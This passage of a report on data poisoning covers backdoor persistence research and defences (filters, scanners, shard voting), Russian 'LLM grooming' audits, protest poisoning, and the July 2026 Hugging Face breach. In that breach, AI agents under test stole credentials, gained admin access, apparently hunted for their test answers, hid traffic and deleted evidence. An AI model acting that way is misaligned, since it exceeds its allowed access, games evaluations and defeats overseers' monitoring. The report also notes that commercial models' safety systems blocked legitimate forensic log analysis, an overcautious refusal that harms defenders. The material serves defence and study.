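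Targeted correction worked much faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and 2,000 nearly eliminated the Pythia backdoor. These results overstate how well the defence would work in practice, because the examples train against the exact behaviour the attacker planted, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no reason to write them.

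The wider evidence on whether further training removes backdoors is mixed. Fendley and colleagues describe a backdoor, triggered by future news headlines, that clean fine-tuning removed completely, but they also cite attacks that survived. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors in Anthropic's models persisted through safety training, especially in larger models, though the researchers had planted these backdoors by fine-tuning rather than during pretraining.

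Hu and colleagues' experiment is the strongest evidence that poison from pretraining can last. In their 4-billion-parameter model, the file-path backdoor worked on 30% of requests right after pretraining and on 92% after the first round of clean fine-tuning, which taught the model to act as an agent and so also let it act on the backdoor. Two further rounds made almost no difference. The backdoor persisted more in larger models, with final success rates of 13%, 52% and 93% from smallest to largest.

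The wording of the poison also mattered. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, like a software manual, produced the 93% result, while sample conversations that demonstrated it produced only 3%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a learned response more easily than a learned fact.

A developer can also try to remove a suspected backdoor. *TARE* (2026) tested further fine-tuning and fine-pruning, which combines fine-tuning with cutting out suspicious parts of the network, on eight backdoored versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. Each method met the removal target in seven of the eight. But fine-tuning lowered scores on a broad knowledge test by about 9 percentage points, and fine-pruning lowered them by about 15. Most of that loss also occurred in models that had never been poisoned, so using either method on every model as a precaution would weaken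 clean models too.

### Filtering the data

Developers already filter web text for quality, and the random tokens in the gibberish experiment would be fairly easy to filter out. The researchers put their documents straight into the training data, so 250 is the number that must get past any filter. If a filter caught 99% of the poisoned documents, an attacker would have to submit 25,000 to get 250 through. That is a real obstacle, but automated posting might overcome it.

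Finding out whether an attack took place is harder. If the documents in a 260-billion-token dataset average 1,000 tokens, the dataset contains 260 million documents. A filter that flags 1% of harmless documents will flag 2.6 million of them, along with at most 250 poisoned ones. The developer can discard everything flagged without losing much data, but there are too many documents for anyone to read in search of an attack.

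Filters can miss almost all the poisoned samples in some attacks. Draganov and colleagues told one model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer everyday questions briefly. They deleted every answer that alluded to the target, then fine-tuned other models on the rest, and those models also came to favour the target. Even with a full description of the attack, an AI reviewer found at most 5.8% of the poisoned samples. None of the team's main filters caught more than 6%, roughly the rate at which they flagged clean data. The same kinds of filter had caught every poisoned sample in a conventional backdoor attack that used an odd trigger word.

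Rewriting every answer with another model weakened the attack in most cases but did not stop it. In GPT-4.1, for example, the share of answers naming Catholicism as a favourite fell from 64% to 44%. The attacker in these tests had written the entire dataset, or half of it in the backdoor version, so the tests don't show that a few hundred such samples would work.

Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must commit to the poison first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. This advantage depends on inspection detecting the poison. When it can't, checking where the data came from is more useful, because a developer can refuse data from an unknown source even if it looks harmless.

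### Searching the finished model

A defender who has only the finished model can try to recover the trigger from it. Bullwinkel and colleagues' Trigger-in-the-Haystack scanner (2026) has a model generate text without a prompt and searches that text for traces of memorised poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this sampling on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. This was a hard case for the method, because the trigger was an obsessive tone rather than a fixed phrase that the model could have memorised.

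Other researchers look at the model's internal activity. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language-switching backdoors in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and found internal features that distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Switching off some features suppressed the behaviour, though the features that detected the trigger were not always the ones that controlled the output. The researchers already knew the triggers and could compare prompts with and without them, which a defender usually can't do.

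Questioning the model takes fewer resources but easily misses a backdoor. When Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models directly about their preferences, an AI judge flagged a problem in every evaluation, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The method did much worse on models that showed the preference only after a trigger.

### Voting among separately trained models

Unlike filters and scanners, the defence Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed in *Deep Partition Aggregation* doesn't require any idea of what the poison looks like. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, called shards, trains one model on each, and has all the models vote on each answer. A fixed rule assigns each example to a shard based only on the example's own content, such as its hash, so adding one example can't move any others.

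Suppose the winning answer gets V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂. One planted example enters one shard and, at worst, gives the attacker complete control of that shard's model. The most damaging use of that control is to move a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by two. An attacker who plants k examples can control at most k models, so the original answer is certain to survive if:

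V₁ − k > V₂ + k

V₁ − V₂ > 2k

To withstand 250 planted examples, the margin must exceed 500 votes. The margin can't exceed the number of models voting, so the developer needs at least 501 separately trained models, and all of them must agree. If the vote splits 80% to 20%, the margin is only 60% of the models, and the developer needs about 835. Altering an existing example can change two votes instead of one, because it may remove the old version from one shard and add the new version to another.

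This method is impractical for pretraining because each model gets too little data. Splitting 260 billion tokens among 501 models leaves each with about 519 million, which at 20 tokens per parameter suits a model with 26 million parameters. The smallest model in the 250-document experiment was 23 times larger. In Levine and Feizi's tests, the protection was also much weaker on a harder task. When classifying handwritten digits, their method guaranteed that more than 500 planted examples would not change the answer for at least half the test images. When classifying small colour photographs, it guaranteed this against only nine.

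Fine-tuning is a better fit because each model can start from the same pretrained one and needs little extra data. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, divided 50,000 examples of tool use equally among 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model. For the median request, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples to make the group vote for a different tool. The group picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Answering took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3, although enough processors in parallel could recover the original speed. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, so all 500 copies would inherit any backdoor already in the shared pretrained model.

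The guarantee also assumes the worst case, in which one bad example is enough to take over a model. Ghitu and Wicker found that using just 20 models cut the highest success rate of a practical attack that poisoned 10% of the data from 48.9% to 5.7%. A method that gives the same guarantee with much less computation may not exist. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture holds, shard voting with the most data-efficient models is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

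Hu and colleagues conclude that developers can't guarantee clean data and should restrict what a finished agent can do. They recommend running it in an isolated environment with least privilege and requiring a person to approve risky commands. These limits can stop an agent from running an attacker's script even if nobody has found the trigger, but they do little against a backdoor that only changes what a chatbot tells its users.

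## Public campaigns to feed false data to AI: the Pravda network and Poison Fountain

Researchers did most of the poisoning described so far, and they kept it to their own copies of the data. Other groups put false material on the open web for AI systems to pick up. The largest known effort is the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Russian news sites. Protesters against AI run smaller efforts, including Poison Fountain, which supplies faulty code for websites to pass to crawlers, and a Reddit group that invents news stories.

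### The Pravda network

Sadeghi and Blachez's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), a report for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, made the network widely known. The report, which the AI Incident Database (2025) reproduces in full, dates the network's launch to April 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, administers the sites.

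The network republishes in dozens of languages material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and does no reporting of its own. By early 2025 it had about 150 sites, of which roughly 40 posed as local news for parts of Ukraine and 70 targeted the rest of Europe. Others covered a single subject, such as NATO or Donald Trump.

The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, counted an average of 20,273 new articles every 48 hours, or about 3.6 million a year. Hardly anyone reads them. One of the main English-language sites had 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The non-profit concluded that the articles were probably meant for machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming", after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots.

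That is a reasonable guess, but the evidence of intent is indirect. The plainest statement of the aim comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. He told a conference there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The network has carried Dougan's stories, but NewsGuard doesn't show that he runs it. The network may also publish so much because Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and an article count is easy to inflate.

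If a crawler saved a full year of the Pravda network's articles, they would make up about 0.17% of a snapshot the size of Common Crawl's latest. The finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor doesn't apply here, because the network isn't teaching models a rare trigger. Its claims compete with everything else on the web about the same events, so they are most likely to influence a model on subjects that few other sites cover.

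### Two audits, two answers

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. Its analysts asked about each claim as a neutral user, as someone who assumed the claim was true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Fifty-six answers (12%) linked to false stories on the network's sites.

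In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found far lower rates. On 22 April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, running four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

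The two audits differ less on how often chatbots gave links (12% and 8%) than on how often they repeated false claims (34% and 5%). This suggests much of the gap in repeated claims comes from how the questions were worded and the answers scored. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots explained a ban that never happened. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it. Questions that presuppose a falsehood are a fair test because people ask them, but they measure something different from neutral questions.

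NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious, while the academic team counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Another twenty answers in the team's study cited Pravda but called the claim unverified or described "conflicting reports". Counting all twenty as misinformation would raise the team's rate from 5% to about 10%, so scoring alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

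The choice of chatbots also matters, because each searches the web differently. The team's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), attributes 28 of the 34 citations to Copilot and the other six to Grok. Copilot cited Pravda in 27% of its answers, compared with an average of 8% across the four chatbots, and on three questions it did so in every session.

Timing may also have mattered. The academic test took place almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published, and fact-checks of the same claims could have reached the search results by then. When a commentator at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) informally retried two of NewsGuard's questions that November, ChatGPT and Copilot labelled the claims false and linked to fact-checkers.

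### Gaps in reliable coverage

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever else exists. Their three questions about widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced no Pravda links. The links appeared in answers to narrow questions, for example about American biological laboratories in Armenia. They argue that successful grooming would have shown up across all types of question.

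This explanation accounts well for the links, but it covers fewer of the false answers. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood, and it never cited Pravda. Those answers could have come from uncited search results, training data or fabrication, and the audit can't show which.

Lawfare argues that data voids and deliberate manipulation can also work together, since a campaign can fill a void with its own stories. Alyukov and colleagues accept that this is possible but doubt that it describes Pravda, which copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately instead of concentrating on neglected subjects. However, someone who asks about a neglected subject gets the same result whether or not the campaign targeted it.

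Later audits are partly consistent with this. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) used software to generate questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. They give the totals in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026). The non-profit Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose data voids for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos tested claims from a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. For a NATO-accredited research centre, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) studied LLM answers about Latvia's election in *LLM grooming, measured*.

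| Audit | Subject of the questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false claims, asked in three ways | 450 | 34% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions based on false claims | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% matched Kremlin narratives on propaganda-based questions, fewer on ordinary ones |
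| Demos, via InternetUA | Claims from a sanctioned outlet | 3,000 | About one in six supported or amplified the claims |
| GDI | Contested claims with little mainstream coverage | 256 | About 70% repeated the claim, with or without a warning |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvia's 2026 election | 18,263 | Hostile-state sources cited in 34.6% of Russian, 9.8% of English and 4.0% of Latvian answers |

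GDI's 70% and Greene and Shapiro's "under 10%" are compatible, because GDI sought out the questions on which chatbots do worst. Data voids explain the Latvian result less well, because hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects. Most of these sources were official Russian media and institutions, and Pravda accounted for only 1%. The answers were generally factual, but they rarely identified these sources as state-affiliated. A Russian-speaking voter is therefore far more likely to see the Kremlin's acknowledged outlets than its covert ones in a chatbot's answers.

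### Did the campaign change training or only search results?

Most of this evidence concerns retrieval. In one of NewsGuard's examples, a chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025 about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump. NewsGuard published its findings on 6 March. A developer is unlikely to have collected that article, trained a model on it and released the model within two weeks, so the claim almost certainly came from a search.

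To prove that the Pravda network affected a model's training, researchers would have to find the network's text in the training dataset, then show that the model reproduces it with search switched off. The best evidence would come from training two otherwise identical models, one with the text and one without, and comparing their answers.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, came close to doing this for Chinese state media. They compared articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected with the Chinese-language portion of CulturaX, an open training dataset. More than 3.1 million documents in that portion, or 1.64%, shared long passages with the articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

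The team then gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from this material. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data. To test whether such material changes a model's answers, the researchers continued training Llama 2, an openly published model from Meta, on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect.

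Finally, they asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Human judges, who didn't know which was which, rated the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50%. The team acknowledges that no single test is conclusive, because nobody outside the companies can retrain a commercial model without the state media. Together, the tests are strong evidence that government-controlled text affects models through training, whether or not any government intended it.

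No comparable study of the Pravda network appears to exist. One would also have to separate Pravda's influence from that of Russia's official state media, which Pravda copies. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 8.26 million English-language pages from those state outlets in FineWeb, a widely used training dataset. A model that repeats a Kremlin claim may have learned it from RT, so researchers would need to test for phrases that appear only on Pravda's sites, such as its translation errors.

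### Poisoning as foreign influence

In a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), dated April 2026 and posted in July, Hershkovitz treats it as established that the network has poisoned the training data behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. He cites reports that the chatbots gave no warnings about Pravda's content, and a count of more than 1,900 links to the network across 44 language editions of Wikipedia, about 79% of them in the Russian and Ukrainian editions.

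The chatbots' answers don't show whether the false claims came from training data or from a web search. The Wikipedia links are more worrying, since developers do train on Wikipedia, and Hershkovitz describes edits that recast the invasion as an "internal conflict". But training on Wikipedia can take in only the sentence an editor wrote from a linked article, not the article itself, and only if other editors leave that sentence in place.

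Hershkovitz's broader argument doesn't depend on this case. He argues that poisoning doesn't have to reach and persuade people, as ordinary propaganda does, or gain access to a protected system, as hacking usually does. An analyst who never sees the planted article may still rely on an AI summary that draws on it. Checking the summary against Wikipedia won't help if the same campaign has edited Wikipedia. Hershkovitz also warns that poisoned data could lie dormant until a crisis.

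He presents four cases as real-world poisoning, but two of them, the 2023 work on web datasets and an experiment on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, were research demonstrations. The clearest actual attack, and the oldest, came in 2016, when Twitter users bombarded Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, with racist messages. Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Few chatbots now learn so directly from conversations with strangers.

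Hershkovitz recommends that governments defend public datasets and model repositories, and require provenance records from the start. He also wants exercises in which analysts work with plausible but wrong AI output. That advice is useful even if Pravda has never altered a model, because a false search result can mislead an analyst just as an altered model can.

### Poison Fountain and r/poison

Poison Fountain launched in January 2026 with the stated aim of trying to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". As Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, the project gives website owners links to hide in their pages. Crawlers that follow them receive a practically endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. The organisers are anonymous, but one told The Register, a technology news site, that members work for major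 American AI companies and that regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread worldwide.

The number of websites that have joined is unknown, and the project has published no evidence that it has damaged a model. It aims to make models worse in general, which seems to depend on the share of the training data that is poisoned, so a few hundred files probably wouldn't be enough. Developers can also discard code that fails to run, though code that runs but gives wrong results is harder to catch.

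The Reddit group r/poison also dates from January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members post invented stories in the conversational style that AI developers value. In one story, Trump died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after the vice president bit him. For a time, users who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo got an AI summary that said Trump was dead. The summary has since been corrected, which suggests that the AI retrieved the story when answering rather than learned it in training. Reddit has taken no action against the group because it considers the posts obvious satire, but DuckDuckGo's users saw the false claim without the rest of the post, which would have shown them it was a joke.

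### Is protest poisoning justified?

The argument for poisoning starts with consent. AI companies copied vast amounts of writing, art and code without asking, and many of the resulting copyright disputes are still in court. A notice asking crawlers to stay away works only if their operators respect it, and poisoning gives them a reason to do so. Some artists already use tools such as Nightshade, which subtly alters their pictures to disrupt any model that trains on them but doesn't affect developers who leave the pictures alone.

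Poison Fountain fits this defence badly. The faulty code isn't the website owner's work, and the stated purpose is to damage AI in general, not to keep crawlers out. If the project succeeded, it would put bugs in software written by people who had scraped nothing, and those bugs would reach their customers. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) warns of this kind of collateral damage. Small developers would probably suffer most, since they have less money for filtering. The consent argument is much more convincing for an owner who serves altered copies of their own work only to crawlers that ignored a request to stay away.

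Withholding good text can also do harm. Li and colleagues found that government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state-media pages in FineWeb's 2013 crawls and 93% by 2025. The share rose steeply from late 2024, mainly because editorially independent public broadcasters blocked crawlers. They had every right to do so, but the remaining text was more one-sided.

### What developers can do

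As with expired domains, physical security and staff vetting don't help here, so the defence has to come from choosing and checking sources.

The simplest measure is to exclude known propaganda sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed EU-sanctioned domains and the Pravda network from its training data and filtered other Russian-language text by topic. But the network keeps adding domains, and its material also appears elsewhere. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state media came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would have missed the rest.

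Blocklists have the same weakness in search. In *SWARM* (2026), trained reviewers labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages, and a blocklist missed most of those that supported Russian propaganda. When GDI excluded 191 sites from Claude's searches, the sites went from appearing in 30 of 34 answers to appearing in one, but the number of answers agreeing with the false claim barely differed (10 and 13 of 34, too few to show an effect either way).

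Checking the text itself can catch copies on unlisted sites, but not reliably. The best language model in the SWARM tests scored 0.73 on a scale where 1 means finding every propaganda page with no false alarms. Smaller models often mistook pages that discussed a propaganda claim for pages that endorsed it, which could lead a developer to delete fact-checks.

Removing duplicates reduces the advantage of publishing in volume. FineWeb's developers remove them within each crawl but not between crawls, so the same article can appear again in every new snapshot. Li and colleagues calculate that removing duplicates across the whole collection would cut its state-media articles from 118 million to 58 million. Most translations and reworded copies would remain, and Pravda produces translations in bulk.

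When retrieving information, chatbots could label state-controlled sources and say when they have found no independent confirmation. In GDI's test, when asked whether Russia had captured the village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent verification. Mistral's model, asked the same question eight times, sometimes said there was no evidence and sometimes stated the capture as fact. Alyukov and colleagues also suggest that search companies work with news organisations to cover neglected subjects before others do.

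## A malicious dataset as a way into the pipeline: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

A dataset can do harm as soon as a computer opens it, whereas the planted data in the attacks described so far did harm only after a model trained on it or a chatbot looked it up. In July 2026 intruders uploaded such a dataset to Hugging Face, one of the main websites where AI developers share models and training data. The dataset exploited flaws in the software that loads datasets, and within a day the intruders had administrator access inside the company's systems. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing for hacking ability, and they were apparently looking for the answers to their test.

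### Why Hugging Face opens strangers' files

Hugging Face lets visitors see the first rows of a dataset and search its contents without downloading it. Its servers therefore have to open files that strangers uploaded. The security company Vectra AI calls running untrusted content "a core function, not an edge case" for such a platform.

The machines that do this work are called workers. Datasets come in many formats, so an uploader can include a configuration that tells the loading software where to find the parts of the dataset and how to read them. According to ZenML, which makes software for running AI systems, the loading software accepted any configuration a user supplied. It also ran on workers with access to passwords, internal networks and cloud accounts.

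Chizhik (2026), in *Hugging Face Hacked*, points out that both weaknesses the intruders used had started as convenience features. Chizhik argues that anyone who processes outside data is in effect running outside programs, and should therefore guard the systems that process that data as carefully as the machines that automatically test new code.

### From one file to the internal clusters

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described two ways in which the dataset had run code on a worker. Eleven days later, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) corrected this account. According to the summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the first path made the worker return the contents of its local files, including secrets and the worker's source code, without running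 any code. Only the second path ran the intruders' commands. A ban on code in datasets would therefore have blocked the second path but not the theft of secrets through the first.

The times below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a detailed summary by the IT company noze.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
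| Friday 10 July, 09:41 | The agents find 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset |
| Saturday 11 July, 04:35 | They upload the malicious dataset |
| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | A worker opens it and returns its own settings, including credentials |
| Saturday 11 July, 16:07 | The agents run their first command on a worker |
| Saturday 11 July, 22:43 | A stolen credential gives them administrator access to internal clusters |
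| Monday 13 July, 00:50 | They copy private source code |
| Monday 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cut their network access |

The agents ran code on 41 workers, but most of the damage came from the credentials they collected. The most powerful credential belonged to a connector shared by several clusters, which are groups of machines that engineers manage as one system. noze reports that a setup error had put the connector's account in the administrators' group. The agents did not have to break any encryption or find a new flaw to use the credential.

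Hugging Face's and OpenAI's accounts differ on how far this access went. According to noze's summary of the Hugging Face timeline, the connector gave administrator access to several clusters. OpenAI reports administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and says that in another, the agents started a program that had control of the underlying machine.

Hugging Face's controls partly contained the breach. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* explains that network restrictions kept the agents out of the site's main production database, although OpenAI had first said that they breached it. The agents did read a smaller internal database that served the dataset previews. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against stores of credentials and keys, but that the agents still opened one stored object containing 136 keys.

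Hugging Face recovered records of 17,613 actions. Most of them failed, as Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports. The total covers about four and a half days, including two days of preparation on other companies' systems. By noze's daily figures, the three days from 11 to 13 July account for:

7,677 + 3,892 + 1,130 = 12,699 actions

The first leaked secret and the last action were 57 hours and 36 minutes apart, which matches Hugging Face's estimate that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days. There were nearly four actions a minute on average, over a weekend.

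### What the intruders read and copied

On 16 July Hugging Face was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. It later identified five customer datasets and records of searches on the dataset server. In the first version of the timeline, preserved in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the five datasets held solutions to the agents' test. It then softened this to say that the names and files suggested a connection.

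The figure of five datasets, small for a site of this size, covers only customer content. OpenAI reports that the agents also copied four private repositories of Hugging Face's source code and took credentials for its private network, cloud accounts and messaging system. The agents used a key stolen from Hugging Face to forge an access token, which the storage service accepted, and downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account.

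### An attack on the pipeline that could have become poisoning

The malicious dataset worked without anyone training a model on it. The usual defences against poisoning would have come too late, because a filter that looks for odd or low-quality examples has to open the file first. A hash check would have passed, because the file was exactly as its uploader had made it. A signature would have shown only whose key had signed the file, and the agents already had other people's account credentials.

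An intruder in this position could also try to poison stored data. Someone who can edit a popular dataset where it is stored could add 250 poisoned documents in one change, and everyone who downloaded it afterward would receive them. By comparison, few of the comments a stranger posts on the web would reach a training set.

The 14 user credentials offered the simplest way to change datasets. OpenAI says an agent confirmed that the accounts had write access. Anyone who found the credentials could have altered the datasets those accounts could edit, without breaking into Hugging Face, and the site would have recorded the change as an ordinary edit by an authorised user.

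The agents' write access to the company's source code was more dangerous. Changing the loading software could affect every dataset that passes through it, and changing a published package could affect the people who install it. In the Mercor breach of March 2026, for example, attackers stole training data through a poisoned software package.

### What "no evidence of tampering" can establish

Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). The agents did write to some public datasets, which they used to send commands to hijacked workers and to store stolen data, but Hugging Face found no altered content in the models and datasets that other people use.

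According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes to source code, but OpenAI says the agents modified a private repository, proposed the change for inclusion and set off an automated test. Someone then closed the proposal and deleted the modified branch before any of the change reached the live software. Both accounts can be true if the review looked only for changes that remained in the code or reached the live software.

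*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* calls such results "bounded findings" because each covers only what the investigators examined. The results also rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Finding | Evidence | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published software packages and images are unchanged | Their hashes match the expected ones | Tampering before anyone recorded the hashes |
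| No unauthorised change shipped from the source code | Review of the code repositories | Changes that someone made and then removed |
| Nobody wrote to the internal database | Records from the machines examined | Writes from other machines |
| Nobody copied the database in bulk | Records of network traffic | Small or slow copying |
| Public models and datasets are intact | No sign of tampering in the investigation | Edits under a real user's stolen credentials |

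The first finding is the strongest because it comes from checking the files. The others depend more on records, which the agents made hard to read by compressing and scrambling their messages, then sending them through ordinary public websites. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after reproducing the scrambling. An investigator who stopped after the plain search would have truthfully reported no evidence that the rest were stolen.

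*Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September 2026 by an outside team, Swarm traces, describes more than 80,000 pieces of the agents' code and data, which the team reassembled from a public link-shortening service. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used link shorteners but didn't know about this list of links, which had stayed online for over two months. The company said the contents duplicated material it already had, so the discovery doesn't overturn its findings. But the team also reports that the agents tried to delete evidence, so finding no traces is less reassuring.

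The agents apparently wanted test answers, and altering other people's training data wouldn't have helped them get any, which is a reason to believe Hugging Face. Forlini quotes a Hugging Face engineer who found that the agents made every destructive request to the cloud service as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. Large-scale tampering therefore seems unlikely. But a criminal or a foreign intelligence service with the same access might have behaved very differently, so Hugging Face's defences don't deserve all the credit for the good outcome.

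### What hashes and separate logs add

If Hugging Face has a hash of a dataset from before 11 July, it can check whether the file has changed since then, even if an intruder erased all traces of the change. This works only if the intruder couldn't overwrite the hash, because someone who can replace both the file and its hash can make them match. People who downloaded a dataset before the breach can also compare their copies with the current version, without relying on Hugging Face's records.

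Shared datasets also change for good reasons, and a new hash doesn't show who made the change. If the intruder used the owner's stolen credentials, the site's log will list the change under the owner's name. The owner could distinguish their own changes from an intruder's by reviewing them, or by signing each version with a key that never leaves their own computer.

Logs are most useful when an intruder can't edit them. Hugging Face reconstructed much of this attack from the agents' logs, which it recovered from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. This was partly luck, since a more careful intruder might have wiped that machine. Rather than rely on luck, a company can send a copy of every log to a separate system where the workers can add new entries but can't change old ones.

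Records held by another organisation can help too. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved from its agents' activity. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and that it had found the same outside storage account that OpenAI had traced. The match connected two investigations that had begun separately.

### Closing the way in

#### Treat datasets as data

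Hugging Face closed the paths it had identified. More generally, a loader should read rows, columns and images from a dataset and reject any instructions that come with them. It must also restrict which files a dataset can refer to, since the first path leaked secrets without running code. These limits are less convenient for researchers with unusual formats, who may have to convert their data before uploading it. According to the security site trackr.live, this kind of attack through uploaded datasets had been documented since 2024.

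#### Isolate the workers and give them no secrets

Fixing known flaws doesn't protect against new ones, so isolating the workers is probably more valuable. A worker that prepares a preview needs to read one dataset and return a few rows. It doesn't need the company's cloud passwords, a route to internal databases or permission to start programs on other machines. If the worker in July had held no secrets, the first malicious dataset would have exposed little beyond the worker's own software. A later dataset might still have run code, but the intruder couldn't have used the worker to reach anything useful.

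Cloud providers run a metadata service that can issue temporary credentials to programs on a machine, so removing passwords from a worker's files isn't enough. The agents used this service to act as the machine. Forkast lists blocking the workers' access to the service among Hugging Face's repairs, and noze notes that the block covered the whole cluster only after the incident.

It is also safer to give each dataset a fresh worker and delete the worker afterwards. OpenAI describes another flaw that made a worker return fragments of its memory next to the data it was reading. If that worker had just processed another customer's private dataset, the fragments could have included some of that customer's data. Fresh workers take more computing time, and isolation can't make a malicious file harmless, but it limits the damage to a single job.

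#### Narrow the credentials

Hugging Face applied least privilege to the shared connector by replacing its credential with separate ones for each cluster, so stealing one no longer gives access to the other clusters. The company also recommends credentials that expire quickly, which gives an intruder less time to use them. Short lifetimes don't help much if the intruder steals the key that creates new credentials, as happened here, so that key has to stay out of any store that a worker can read.

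Cleaning up after overly broad access takes a lot of work. Hugging Face had to replace credentials across its systems and, according to the training organisation SANS, rebuild about a third of its infrastructure.

#### Make sure an alert reaches someone at the weekend

Several of Hugging Face's security systems noticed the intrusion. *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work*, an analysis by the security company Recorded Future, reports that Hugging Face's AI tools had connected the separate warnings, but the combined alert wasn't rated serious enough to wake the response team in time. noze instead blames a failure to connect the warnings during the attack. Both agree the alert should have had a higher priority.

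The agents ran their first command at 16:07 on Saturday and gained administrator access at 22:43. That left about six and a half hours for someone to see the alert, understand it and disconnect the workers, so Monday morning was too late. Hugging Face says a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Responders also need tools that will work during an attack. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safety systems blocked much of the work because the logs contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it could run on its own machines, and now advises others to have such a model ready before an attack.

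Locks and guards couldn't have stopped an intruder who arrived through a file upload. A converged security programme might have sped up the response, since many organisations staff a physical security desk at weekends that could phone the engineer on call. But the desk would have needed an alert marked urgent, and it wouldn't have had one that Saturday.

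## Training data stolen from a contractor: the Mercor breach of March 2026

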